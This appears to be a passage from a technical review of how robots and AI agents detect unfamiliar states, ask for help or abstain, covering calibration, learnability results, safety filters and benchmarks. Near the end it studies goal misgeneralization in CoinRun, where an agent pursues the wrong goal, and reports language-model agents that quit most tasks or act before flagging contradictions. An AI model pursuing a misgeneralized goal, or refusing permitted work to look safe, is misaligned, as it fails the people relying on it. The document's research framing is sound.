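where *w* is the width on one side, γ is a step size, *p* is the probability that the mentor gives an answer on this step, and *e* is 1 for an action outside the interval and 0 for one inside. With γ = 0.01, *p* = 0.2 and α = 0.1, an action outside adds 0.045 and one inside subtracts 0.005. The two balance when one action in ten falls outside. Dividing by *p* makes up for the steps on which the robot learns nothing.

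In the long run, the share of actions outside the interval approaches α for any sequence of states, even if the mentor changes behaviour. Convergence can be slow, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually run for a limited time. If the robot sees every answer, errors are at most 1 and γ = 0.01, the proven limit on this share after 1,000 steps is about 20%, compared with 10% in the long run. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the actions outside the interval could also all occur on the same dangerous floor.

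The robot asks for help when the interval is wider than a second threshold, which Zhao and colleagues tuned by hand, so the guarantee doesn't cover the decision to ask. The interval's width depends only on past answers, so two floors the robot could meet at the same moment get equally wide intervals, however different the floors are. At a Heaven or Hell junction, the robot would not ask just because the floor was new.

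In a simulated task run by Zhao and colleagues, a robot arm moved a cup to a place the mentor preferred, and the mentor volunteered corrections on about 20% of steps. When the mentor switched to a different place, interventions rose to about 60% of steps with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with a method based on ensemble disagreement. When the robot's starting position changed instead, the two methods performed about equally well. ConformalDAgger is therefore better suited to a changing mentor than to unfamiliar states.

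### Calibrating on faults

Designers can limit misses by calibrating the threshold on dangerous cases instead of familiar ones. Sinha and colleagues do this for their taxiing aircraft, defining a fault as an error of more than 7 degrees in the estimated heading or 1.3 metres in the estimated distance from the centre line. In each trial run, they record the anomaly score at the first fault and ignore later scores, because an alarm at or before the first fault is early enough for the fallback plan to work.

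The ranking rule then works in reverse. Suppose that 19 trial runs of the delivery robot contain a fault, which here means that it proposed a dangerous action. If the robot asks whenever its score is at least as high as the lowest of the 19 fault scores, a new fault escapes only by scoring lower than all of them. The chance of that is 1 in 20. Sinha and colleagues' version has a slightly looser bound:

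probability of a miss ≤ δ + 1/(*F* + 1) + *V*.

*F* is the number of recorded faults, δ is a rate the designers choose, and *V* is the total variation distance between the faults in the trials and those in later use. With 99 faults, δ = 4% and no change in conditions, the limit is 5%.

Calibration used 100 simulated runs, and testing used 900 others. The miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even at a limit of 5%. At a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback took over, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. Calibration needed little data compared with the 40,000 images used to train the neural network.

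A supervisor with perfect knowledge of the aircraft's position kept the trial runs safe by triggering the fallback at each first fault. A mentor could do the same for the delivery robot by riding along and stopping every dangerous proposal. Collecting enough faults is difficult, though. If the robot makes a dangerous proposal in one delivery out of 200, recording 19 faults takes about 3,800 supervised deliveries. If all 19 faults involve wet tile, *V* could still be close to 1 for polished stone, which leaves no guarantee there.

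### When misses can be limited without examples

Could a detector limit misses after seeing only familiar states? Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, analyse this mathematically. If a share *u* of new states is unfamiliar, a detector's risk is

(1 − *u*) · (false alarm rate) + *u* · (miss rate).

Detection is *learnable* if some method, given enough familiar states, can bring this risk as close as desired to the lowest achievable level, whatever the unfamiliar states are.

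The best threshold can't be learned from familiar states alone when familiar and unfamiliar states overlap. Suppose the robot can't distinguish dry stone from waxed stone, dry stone makes up 20% of its familiar floors, and every unfamiliar floor is waxed stone. If *u* is the proportion of all floors that are unfamiliar, flagging all stone gives a risk of 0.2(1 − *u*), and flagging none gives a risk of *u*. Flagging all stone is better if *u* is above one sixth, but the robot can't estimate *u* from familiar floors.

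A detector can still miss unfamiliar floors even when their readings don't overlap with those of familiar floors. Suppose that gloss is the only reading, that familiar floors have gloss values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that all unfamiliar floors share a single value that no familiar floor has. A detector that accepts 99% of the range raises false alarms on 1% of familiar floors. But if the unfamiliar value is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the detector also has a 99% chance of missing it. Observing more familiar floors doesn't help, because they never show which value is missing.

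*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses an example of this sort to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is possible. It shows that no method can guarantee an expected risk below *u*(1 − *u*) in all cases without overlap. At *u* = 10%, this bound is 9%, compared with a risk of 10% for a robot that never asks.

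The problem remains when success is measured by AUROC, which needs no threshold. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Both groups also find assumptions that make detection possible. Fang and colleagues show that, for common neural network detectors and familiar and unfamiliar states that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible states is finite. It is also learnable if some detector in the chosen class makes no errors and neither kind of state is too concentrated or too thinly spread. The limit on concentration resembles the smoothness condition that Algorithm 2 relies on, and rules out the single dangerous gloss value.

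Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two meanings of "enough" familiar states. Under *uniform* learnability, designers can calculate a sufficient number in advance. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the method eventually collects enough, but nobody can put a limit on the number beforehand. Several negative results hold only for the uniform kind:

| Assumption about the states | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
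|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar states don't overlap | No | No |
| Known minimum gap between them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of either kind changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more coordinates) | No | No |
| The same, and familiar states have a probability density | Yes | No |

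The second row describes the nearest-neighbour test. If every unfamiliar state is more than 0.2 from every familiar one, a robot with a threshold of 0.2 never misses an unfamiliar state. Its false alarms decline as its examples fill in the familiar region. The approach in the third row works without such a gap because few unfamiliar states can lie very close to familiar ones. If states have two coordinates and the density of unfamiliar states changes at a constant maximum rate, halving the threshold reduces the unfamiliar share near each example to an eighth. Covering the familiar region then takes about four times as many examples, so the total share the robot could miss falls by half.

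A known gap can also be used with conformal calibration. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and calibration for 1% false alarms gives a threshold of 0.15. The robot then has at most 1% false alarms and no misses. If calibration gives 0.3 instead, the two requirements conflict, and the designers need more demonstrations to lower the scores of familiar states.

Algorithm 2's task is easier than the one in these theorems, where accepting any unfamiliar state counts as an error, even if the state is harmless. Local generalization limits the harm from accepting a state just inside the threshold, and it rules out a single fatal gloss value among safe ones.

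### Choosing a threshold from costs

Designers have to choose the false alarm rate themselves, because calibration doesn't determine it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) accepts false alarms in about 10% of successful episodes. *Foresight* (2026) picks the rate that maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of normal episodes that raise no alarm. This measure gives one percentage point of misses the same weight as one percentage point of false alarms, so it is unsuitable when a miss can be fatal.

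A better rule compares the cost of a question, *q*, with the cost of a catastrophe, *K*. The robot should ask whenever acting alone would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than *q*/*K*. If a question costs $1 of the mentor's time and a catastrophe costs $1,000,000, the threshold is one in a million.

Local generalization turns this into a distance. If the default algorithm is wrong with probability *m*, acting alone at distance *d* adds a risk of at most *mLd*, so the robot should ask when *d* exceeds *q*/(*KmL*). With *m* = 0.1 and *L* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0001. Since designers seldom know *L*, they can use estimated error rates instead and choose the threshold that minimises

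expected cost per step = *q*[(1 − *u*)α + *u*(1 − δ)] + *Kuh*δ.

Here α is the false alarm rate, δ is the miss rate, and *h* is the probability that a miss leads to a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. The first term covers all questions, including the useful ones.

Suppose one step in 1,000 is unfamiliar and *h* is 1%, so a miss costs $10,000 on average. The table gives invented error rates for four thresholds and the expected results over 100,000 steps.

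| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Questions | Misses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1% | 20% | 180 | 20 | $200,180 |
| 0.20 | 1% | 4% | 1,095 | 4 | $41,095 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 1% | 5,094 | 1 | $15,094 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 0.5% | 30,070 | 0.5 | $35,070 |

The best of the four thresholds is 0.10. Choosing by balanced accuracy would lead to 0.20, which costs nearly three times as much. The designers don't need exact costs, because 0.10 remains the best as long as a miss costs between about $1,300 and $50,000 on average.

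The miss rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the designers tested 100 unfamiliar floors and the detector missed one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%, which would raise the expected cost at 0.10 to about $52,000. Using such upper limits is safer than using the estimates. The designers should also measure *h* on the states that the detector misses, because the default algorithm may be more likely to make mistakes in those states.

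Designers who do not want to assign a numerical penalty to a catastrophe can set a maximum risk, then choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest questions. In the table, a limit of 0.5% per 100,000 steps would require a threshold of 0.05 and about 30,000 questions.

The loss from a catastrophe should include all the reward the robot would have collected afterwards. This loss is larger at the start of a long run than near the end, which favours a lower threshold for longer runs, as in the theoretical formula.

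## Falling back without a mentor

A robot that stops whenever it meets something new may stay safe, but it never finds out which new things it could have handled. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) analyse how much an agent can learn when it has no mentor and its only safe option is to do nothing.

### Committing or abstaining

In each round of Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent observes an input *x*, a list of *n* numbers, and chooses between two actions. It can *commit*, which means following a policy it has already learned, or *abstain*, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Suppose the delivery robot receives a series of unrelated requests, each to drive over a different floor. It either accepts each request and drives as it learned to at the factory, or declines.

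The origin represents a fully familiar input, and committing there earns a positive reward. An input's distance from the origin, ‖*x*‖, measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing is Lipschitz continuous with constant *L*, so committing at distance *d* loses less than *Ld*. Losses are unbounded only because inputs can be arbitrarily far from the origin. Regret compares the agent with an agent that knows every reward and always picks the better action.

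Theorem 4.1 shows that the agent must take distance into account before it tries anything. Suppose the average distance from the origin is infinite, as it is for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and committing earns 1 − *L*‖*x*‖. An agent that always commits in the first round earns *L*‖*x*‖ − 1 less than it would by abstaining. Since the average of ‖*x*‖ is infinite, the agent's expected regret is infinite after a single round. Standard bandit algorithms fail here because they start by trying every action at least once.

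Caution isn't always enough either (Theorem 4.2). Suppose every input in a run of *T* rounds lies at distance *T*, and committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − *LT* in a bad one. As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent learns nothing before it first commits, so the probability *p* that it ever commits is the same in both worlds. Its expected regret is at least (1 − *p*)*T* in the good world and *p*(*LT* − 1) in the bad one. With *L* = 1 and *T* = 1,000, at least one of these is about 500 or more, whatever *p* is.

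### Trying what is not too far away

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns inside a ball of radius ln *T* around the origin. It divides the space into cubes, or bins, with sides of length *w* = *T*^(−1/(*n*+2)), and trusts every bin that touches the ball. In each round it does the following:

1. If the input lies outside the trusted bins, it abstains.
2. If earlier rewards in the input's bin already show that committing there is harmful, it abstains.
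3. Otherwise it commits and adds the observed reward to the bin's average.

A bin counts as harmful once

(average reward) + γ(*k*) + *L*√*n* · *w* < 0.

γ(*k*) is a margin for noise, which shrinks as 1/√*k* after *k* commits in the bin. The last term allows for variation within the bin, since two points in it can be up to √*n* · *w* apart. The agent never commits again in a bin that meets this condition.

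Theorem 5.2 bounds the expected regret, leaving out constant factors, by

(*L* + σ²) · *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) · (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* · ν̄(ln *T*).

σ is the noise level, and ν̄(ln *T*) is the probability that an input lies at least ln *T* from the origin. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball, and the second is the reward the agent may give up by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than *T* for any fixed distribution of inputs, so the average regret approaches zero.

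However, the second term can fall very slowly. With one coordinate and standard Cauchy inputs, about 4.6% of inputs lie outside the ball at *T* = 10^6, and 2.3% do at *T* = 10^12. With Gaussian inputs of unit variance, practically none do at either value of *T*.

The first term is large even for two coordinates. At *T* = 1,000,000, the radius is about 13.8, the side of a bin is about 0.032, and there are roughly 600,000 bins. If the inputs were spread evenly, the robot would visit each bin fewer than twice. With *L* = 1 and a noise level of 1, it needs about 120 commits to close a bin whose average reward is −1, but only two if the average is −10.

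Without constants, the first term is about 80 million. A robot that declines every request has a regret of at most 1,000,000, so the theorem doesn't show that the algorithm does better. The term falls below *T* only when *T* reaches about 10^20 rounds.

Liaw and Plaut's simulations suggest that the algorithm does much better than its bound. They ran it for up to 500,000 rounds on one-dimensional inputs, either Gaussian or Cauchy, with a commit reward of either 1 everywhere or 1 − |*x*|. It did well in all four combinations. A standard algorithm without caution did well in three but failed badly with Cauchy inputs and the reward 1 − |*x*|. The most extreme of 500,000 Cauchy inputs is typically hundreds of thousands of units from zero, so a single commit there can lose about as much reward as the whole run could gain.

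### How cautious the algorithm is

The algorithm isn't especially cautious within the ball. A bin with no data has an infinite margin γ, so the robot always commits on its first visit. The robot drives onto any polished stone that lies in a trusted bin.

The radius also does not adjust to the units used to describe states. If the robot describes floors by roughness and gloss between 0 and 1, no floor is more than 1.42 from the origin, wherever within that range the designers put the origin. A radius of 13.8 then covers every possible floor, so unfamiliarity never makes the robot abstain.

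The model allows for this through *L*. If a fall down the stairs carries a penalty of 1,000,000 and can happen on one of these floors, *L* must be at least about 700,000. The regret bound still holds, but it is proportional to *L*, so it is useless for any realistic run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model no error is irreparable for every *T*, because a long enough run makes up for any fixed loss.

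Designers who know *L* could instead set the radius based on the largest single loss they will accept. With *L* = 1 and a limit of 5, the radius is about 5. Standard Cauchy inputs fall outside this radius about 12.6% of the time, and that share stays the same however long the robot runs.

### Wrong distances and wrong positions

Liaw and Plaut assume that the agent observes every input exactly. The bounds below are a new derivation from their lemmas, not published theorems.

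First suppose that the detector underestimates the distance from the origin by up to η, while the robot still assigns inputs to the right bins. The detector can then accept inputs up to η beyond the edge of the trusted region, which raises the worst single loss by only *L*η. With *T* = 1,000,000, *n* = 2 and η = 0.05, that loss rises from about 13.86*L* to 13.91*L*. With a mentor, the same error raised the damage bound sixfold because the threshold was only 0.01. Without a mentor, the radius of the trusted region grows with the length of the run, so a fixed error matters less in longer runs.

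Over-reporting distances by up to η makes the robot decline some inputs just inside the ball, so the second term of the regret bound becomes *T* · ν̄(ln *T* − η), which still grows more slowly than *T*.

Occasional large errors are far more dangerous. Suppose the detector labels any input as familiar with fixed probability δ, however far it is from earlier inputs. In the setting of Theorem 4.1, the robot then commits in the first round with probability at least δ, so its expected regret is infinite even if δ is one in a billion. With a mentor, a single miss could add at most 1 to the damage bound.

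Errors in position cause a separate problem because the robot also uses positions to sort inputs into bins. If each reported position can be wrong by up to η, two inputs in the same bin can be 2η further apart than the robot assumes, and their rewards can differ by an extra 2*L*η. Even if the designers widen γ to allow for this, the robot may keep committing on bad inputs in a bin whose average looks acceptable, or keep declining good ones in a bin it has closed. These mistakes can add as much as 2*L*η*T* to the regret, or 100,000 over a million rounds when *L* = 1 and η = 0.05.

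Some regret of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose half the requests involve a floor where committing earns 0.05, and the other half involve a floor 0.1 away where committing loses 0.05. If the sensors place both floors at the midpoint, the robot can't tell them apart. It earns 0 on average whether it commits or declines, while a robot that could distinguish them would earn 0.025 per round. The difference is 25,000 over a million rounds, and neither smaller bins nor a longer run reduces the gap per round.

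The bins also require more information than most detectors supply. The robot can use a single unfamiliarity score to tell whether an input lies inside the ball, but not where. Two floors on opposite sides of the origin, each 5 away, have the same score, yet they are 10 apart and their rewards may differ by 10*L*. The robot needs either coordinates or the distances between individual inputs, which it could use to group similar inputs.

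The two settings therefore make quite different demands:

| | With a mentor (Algorithm 2) | Without a mentor (abstention) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns from | The mentor's actions | Noisy rewards from its own commits |
| Where inputs come from | An adversary, within limits, and the agent's own earlier actions | Independent draws from one fixed distribution |
| Whether designers must know *L* | No | Yes, along with the noise level |
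| Largest loss from one mistake on a trusted input | *L*ε, which shrinks in longer runs | About *L* ln *T*, which grows |
| What similarity measurements it needs | Distance to stored states with the same action | Distance from the origin, and positions |

Independence of inputs is the hardest of these assumptions for a moving robot to satisfy, because its next input depends on what it has just done.

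### When detection comes too late

Stopping when a state is unfamiliar is a safe rule only if the robot can stop before reaching that state. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If its detector correctly flags polished stone as unfamiliar, but only from 0.4 metres away, the robot will end up at least 0.6 metres onto the stone even if it brakes at once.

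Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, illustrates the problem with a drone that looks only one time step ahead to avoid crashes. It flies straight towards a tree because nothing is immediately in front of it, and by the time the tree is close, the drone can't turn fast enough. Kang calls a state irrecoverable if it is acceptable in itself but leads to an unacceptable one whatever the agent does. Similarly, an agent can reach a state where every familiar-looking action leads somewhere it has never been.

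Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore score each action by the most unfamiliar point on the best path that follows it. They start from the density *P*(*s*, *a*) of states and actions in the training data, so that −log *P* is large for rare combinations. The *Lyapunov density model* is

*G*(*s*, *a*) = the minimum, over all future actions, of the largest −log *P* along the path.

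If the agent takes only actions whose *G* is at or below a threshold, it can always continue without exceeding that threshold. The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a resting point.

A computer can calculate *G* by setting it to −log *P* and then repeatedly applying

*G*(*s*, *a*) ← max{ −log *P*(*s*, *a*), min over *a′* of *G*(*s′*, *a′*) },

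where *s′* is the state that follows *s* and *a*. For example, suppose the threshold is 5 and the delivery robot can drive on or turn back. Driving on scores 2 and leads to a ramp, where the only possible action scores 3. The ramp leads to polished stone, where every action scores 9. Turning back scores 4 and leads to carpet, where the robot can continue at 2.

A one-step test allows both driving on and turning back, and rates driving on as more familiar. But the first update raises the ramp's score to 9, and the second raises the score for driving on to 9. Turning back stays at 4, so the robot turns back while it still can.

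Planning a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't fully solve the problem. For any planning horizon *H*, Kang and colleagues construct data in which the next *H* steps all look familiar but the step after them is almost unknown. By the time the planner detects this, the data contain no example of how to go back from there. These planners often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, while the task can take up to 150 times as many.

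An inaccurate familiarity measure weakens the guarantee without necessarily removing it. Let *c* be the lowest probability the designers accept, ε the largest error in log *P*, and *A* a term that combines the errors in learning *G*. If the system settles down after a limited number of steps, Kang and colleagues show that the agent can keep

log *P* ≥ log *c* − *A* · *e*^ε / *c* − ε.

With *c* = 0.01, *A* = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the guaranteed probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.0012. With *c* = 0.001 and the same errors, it falls to about 4 in 100 billion, which is too small to be a useful guarantee. A permissive threshold therefore requires a much more accurate model.

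Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. With each method at its best threshold, a planner that used *G* earned more reward in every task than one that used a one-step density test or disagreement between models. A planner with no constraint rarely succeeded. The threshold still mattered a great deal, since the hopper fell over when the constraint was too loose and stood still when it was too tight.

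Staying near the training data protects the robot only if the behavior in the data was safe. If the recorded trips include many falls, falling counts as familiar.

### Safety filters that distrust their own predictions

Later work addresses both known and unfamiliar dangers. A *world model* is a neural network that compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a *latent*, and predicts how the latent will change after an action. A *latent safety filter* uses these predictions to estimate how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best to avoid failing. If the estimate for a proposed action is too close to failure, a fallback policy takes over.

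The filter can only be reliable if the predictions are accurate. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data include no cases of it entering a forbidden area. When the car is about to drive into that area, the world model predicts that it will jump to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction approves the drive.

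Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, measures how much an ensemble of models disagrees about the next latent state, excluding the noise that each model expects. It treats disagreement above a threshold as a failure, like a collision. The filter then steers away from states where high uncertainty has become unavoidable, as a Lyapunov density model does. They set the threshold by conformal calibration on familiar runs, which limits false alarms but not missed detections.

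In one test with the car, all the dangerous states were missing from the training data. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced recognition of unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced recognition of safe states to 85%. A density estimate based on the latent alone recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% for one based on both the latent and the action.

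Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each method started from 1,000 random positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filter interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
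| UNISafe with total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one attempt in five still failed. The version with total variance, which counts ordinary noise as uncertainty, failed slightly less often but left many more attempts unfinished. The researchers also tested a real robot that played the block-stacking game Jenga, replaying 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

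Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee against failure. Their calibration covers the uncertainty threshold but not the learned estimate of how close the robot is to failure. The method also assumes the robot starts in a safe, familiar state.

Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adapts while the robot is running. It compares each predicted latent with the one the robot then observes, and uses the errors to set a range of plausible predictions. It judges an action by the worst outcome in that range. Such a filter becomes more cautious after the world model has made errors, so it may react too late if the first error is fatal.

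None of these filters can react to something the latent leaves out. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a ball in a simulated maze with a movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model gave the two scenes almost identical latents, and the filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

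This is the same failure as a distance of 0 between dry and waxed stone, and calibration didn't fix it. Mootz and colleagues set every filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions overall. The filter on the world model's latent still accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, and refused 30.2% of safe actions. A filter with its own encoder, trained only on which actions had been safe, accepted 2.9% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block and refused 16.1% of safe ones.

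The ball reached 39% of reachable goals with the first filter and 72% with the second, the same as with no filter. Contacts with the walls or the block ended 7% of runs with the second filter, compared with 48% without a filter. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped very little.

A separate safety encoder therefore seems better than a shared one, at least in this maze. But it needs labelled examples of dangerous actions, and the experiment doesn't show how it would treat a kind of danger missing from those examples.

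### Language models that can quit

An agent can also fall back on its own judgement, without a measured distance. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* with 12 language models on 144 tasks. The models used simulated software tools, such as a bank account or a smart lock, and the instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one task, the user asked the model to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses.

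Each model attempted the tasks with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said that the model could quit, and the third also told it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Compared with the first prompt, the third raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The second raised safety by 0.17.

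The study has no control that quits at random as often as each model does. One is needed because the grader gives full marks for safety to any run without a risky tool call, so quitting early raises the score even if the model chooses badly when to quit. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, quit 72% of tasks under the third prompt, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. If it had abandoned a random 72% of tasks before doing anything, and scored as before on the rest, it would have averaged about 2.45. GPT-5 quit only 12% of tasks and scored 2.11, compared with about 1.93 for random quitting, which is better evidence of good judgement.

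The helpfulness scores don't settle the question. Claude 4 Sonnet quit all but 28% of tasks. Those could contribute at most 0.83 to its average score, which was 1.03, so the grader must have given some credit for quitting, perhaps because the model explained what it needed to know. Bonagiri and colleagues also didn't test the safety instructions without the option to quit, so the two effects can't be separated.

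*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first problem by using pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one and refuse or ask a question in the other, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses scores 0, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5% on 263 pairs, which is much better than chance but far from reliable.

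In some failures, the model detected the problem too late. Seven models that were asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the model received the decisive information but continued in 74% of failures.

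## Testing the effect on safety and performance

Ordinary detection tests compare the scores of familiar and unfamiliar states but don't measure what happens next. A model can therefore do well even if it points out a contradiction only after cancelling the flight, as can a robot that recognises polished stone too late to brake. If the delivery robot flags every new poster on the corridor walls, those alarms count as correct because the posters are new, but the robot hardly delivers anything. Even an early and justified alarm can do harm if the robot responds by stopping in front of a fire exit.

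### Three accurate detectors on a robot arm

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured how far accuracy and safety can diverge. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 test episodes. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes to the task: doubling the box's size in each dimension, making it 20 times heavier, replacing it with a sphere, placing it near the edge of the table, and making it slide sideways at 25 cm per second. They called an episode critical if the box dropped to the floor or the table from more than 10 cm.

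Success at the task did not reliably indicate safety. With the sliding box, the arm succeeded in 44 of 100 episodes, but 68 episodes were critical, so at least 12 of the successful episodes were also critical.

The study compared three detectors. One measures the distance to the nearest training state, one uses a recurrent neural network (an LSTM) to predict the next several states, and the third is PEDM, the prediction-error detector from the earlier benchmarks. Each detector had an average AUROC of about 0.9. Haider and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores in ordinary episodes.

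The fallback was to stop moving. To find out which accidents this could have prevented, Haider and colleagues replayed each critical episode from the same starting conditions, stopping the arm one step before the accident, then two, and so on until the accident no longer happened. Stopping early enough would have prevented 151 of the 198 accidents. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change. An alarm counted as timely only if it came by then. The totals below are calculated from the rates they report for each change.

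| Detector | Average AUROC | Critical episodes with a timely alarm (of 198) | Harmless episodes with an alarm (of 302) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.90 | 90 | 246 |
| LSTM | 0.89 | 108 | 241 |
| PEDM | 0.90 | 122 | 227 |

If stopping the arm after a timely alarm always prevents a critical episode, PEDM reduces the number of critical episodes from 198 to 76, while a perfect detector would reduce it to 47. But PEDM also stops the arm in three quarters of the episodes that would have been safe anyway.

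AUROC didn't even predict which changes a detector would catch in time. The nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.95 for the sliding box and 0.83 for the box near the edge. But it gave a timely alarm in only 18% of critical episodes with the sliding box, compared with 92% for the box near the edge. The box near the edge is in an unusual position from the first step.

The fallback, stopping the arm, could not prevent 47 of the accidents. Of these, 41 involved the sliding box, presumably because the box keeps moving after the arm stops. Better detection would not prevent those 41 accidents, so the designers would need a fallback that holds or blocks the box.

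Haider and colleagues report reward only for the arm without a fallback, where it averaged −7 in the original task and between −19 and −49 after the changes. They didn't trigger the fallback at the detectors' alarm times, so the study doesn't show how much the false alarms would reduce reward. The estimate of 76 also assumes that stopping earlier than necessary is safe.

### What to measure

Designers therefore have to test the agent, the detector and the fallback together. If there is a mentor, they can run many episodes at each threshold and record the average *return* (the total reward in an episode) and the average *ask-for-help percentage* (the share of time steps on which the agent asks the mentor or the mentor is in charge). More help usually means a higher return, so a comparison of two detectors is fair only if both have the same ask-for-help percentage.

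The area under the curve of return against ask-for-help percentage combines all thresholds into one number. Suppose the agent earns 6 by itself, the mentor earns 10, and the agent earns 9 when the mentor is in charge half the time. With straight lines between these points, the area is 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 8.5. If the return rose evenly from 6 to 10, the area would be 8. The area gives every percentage equal weight, so a hospital that can spare a mentor for only 5% of steps should compare the curves at 5% instead.

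The comparison should include an agent that asks for help at random, because a good mentor's help raises the return even at badly chosen moments. A detector is useful only if it beats random asking when both ask for help the same percentage of the time. The random agent can choose at each step or once at the start of each episode, and the two versions can give very different results.

Designers should count catastrophes separately, because an episode with a catastrophe can have the same return as one without. For example, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used a version of the video game CoinRun in which the agent received −5 both for hitting an obstacle and for running out of time. An agent that died immediately therefore had the same return as one that stood still for 1,000 steps. For each episode, designers should record whether a catastrophe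 happened and, if so, how many steps earlier the first alarm came. Haider and colleagues call this interval the *buffer time*. Designers should compare it with the time the fallback needs, because a buffer of five steps is too short if the arm has to stop ten steps before the accident.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores the questions that language-model agents ask. Its measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's questions that were necessary) and recall (the share of necessary questions that the agent asked). Training a model to ask better questions in database tasks also improved its score in software engineering tasks, and vice versa. Higher scores were associated with more completed tasks.

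However, Ask-F1, like balanced accuracy, gives misses and false alarms similar weight. Suppose 40 questions are necessary. One agent asks 32 of them and 32 unnecessary ones, while another asks 20 of them and 5 unnecessary ones. Both score about 0.62, but where a miss can be fatal, the first agent is much safer because it has only 8 misses, compared with 20 for the second.

### The CoinRun test

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin, jumping over gaps and avoiding monsters. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a test in which the coin is always at the right end of the level during training and in a random accessible place afterwards.

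Plaut reports that an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, collects the coin in roughly 95% of levels by the end of training. When the coin moves, the agent ignores it and heads for the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding monsters. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

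More varied training can fix this fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But designers can vary only what they expect to change, so the experiments below keep the original training and let the agent ask for help.

Return alone may not reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, because an agent heading for the wall often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) measured how often this happens with an agent that randomly moved or jumped, always to the right. This agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, only 3.6 percentage points less than a normally trained agent.

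An agent may also earn a low return because it has the wrong goal or because it plays badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates these explanations by also scoring agents on the wrong goal, which the researchers never used for training. An agent that earns little by the intended goal but a lot by the wrong one plays well but pursues the wrong goal. This distinction affects where the agent should ask for help, since it needs help with its jumps if it plays badly and at the coin if it has the wrong goal.

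### Asking after the mistake

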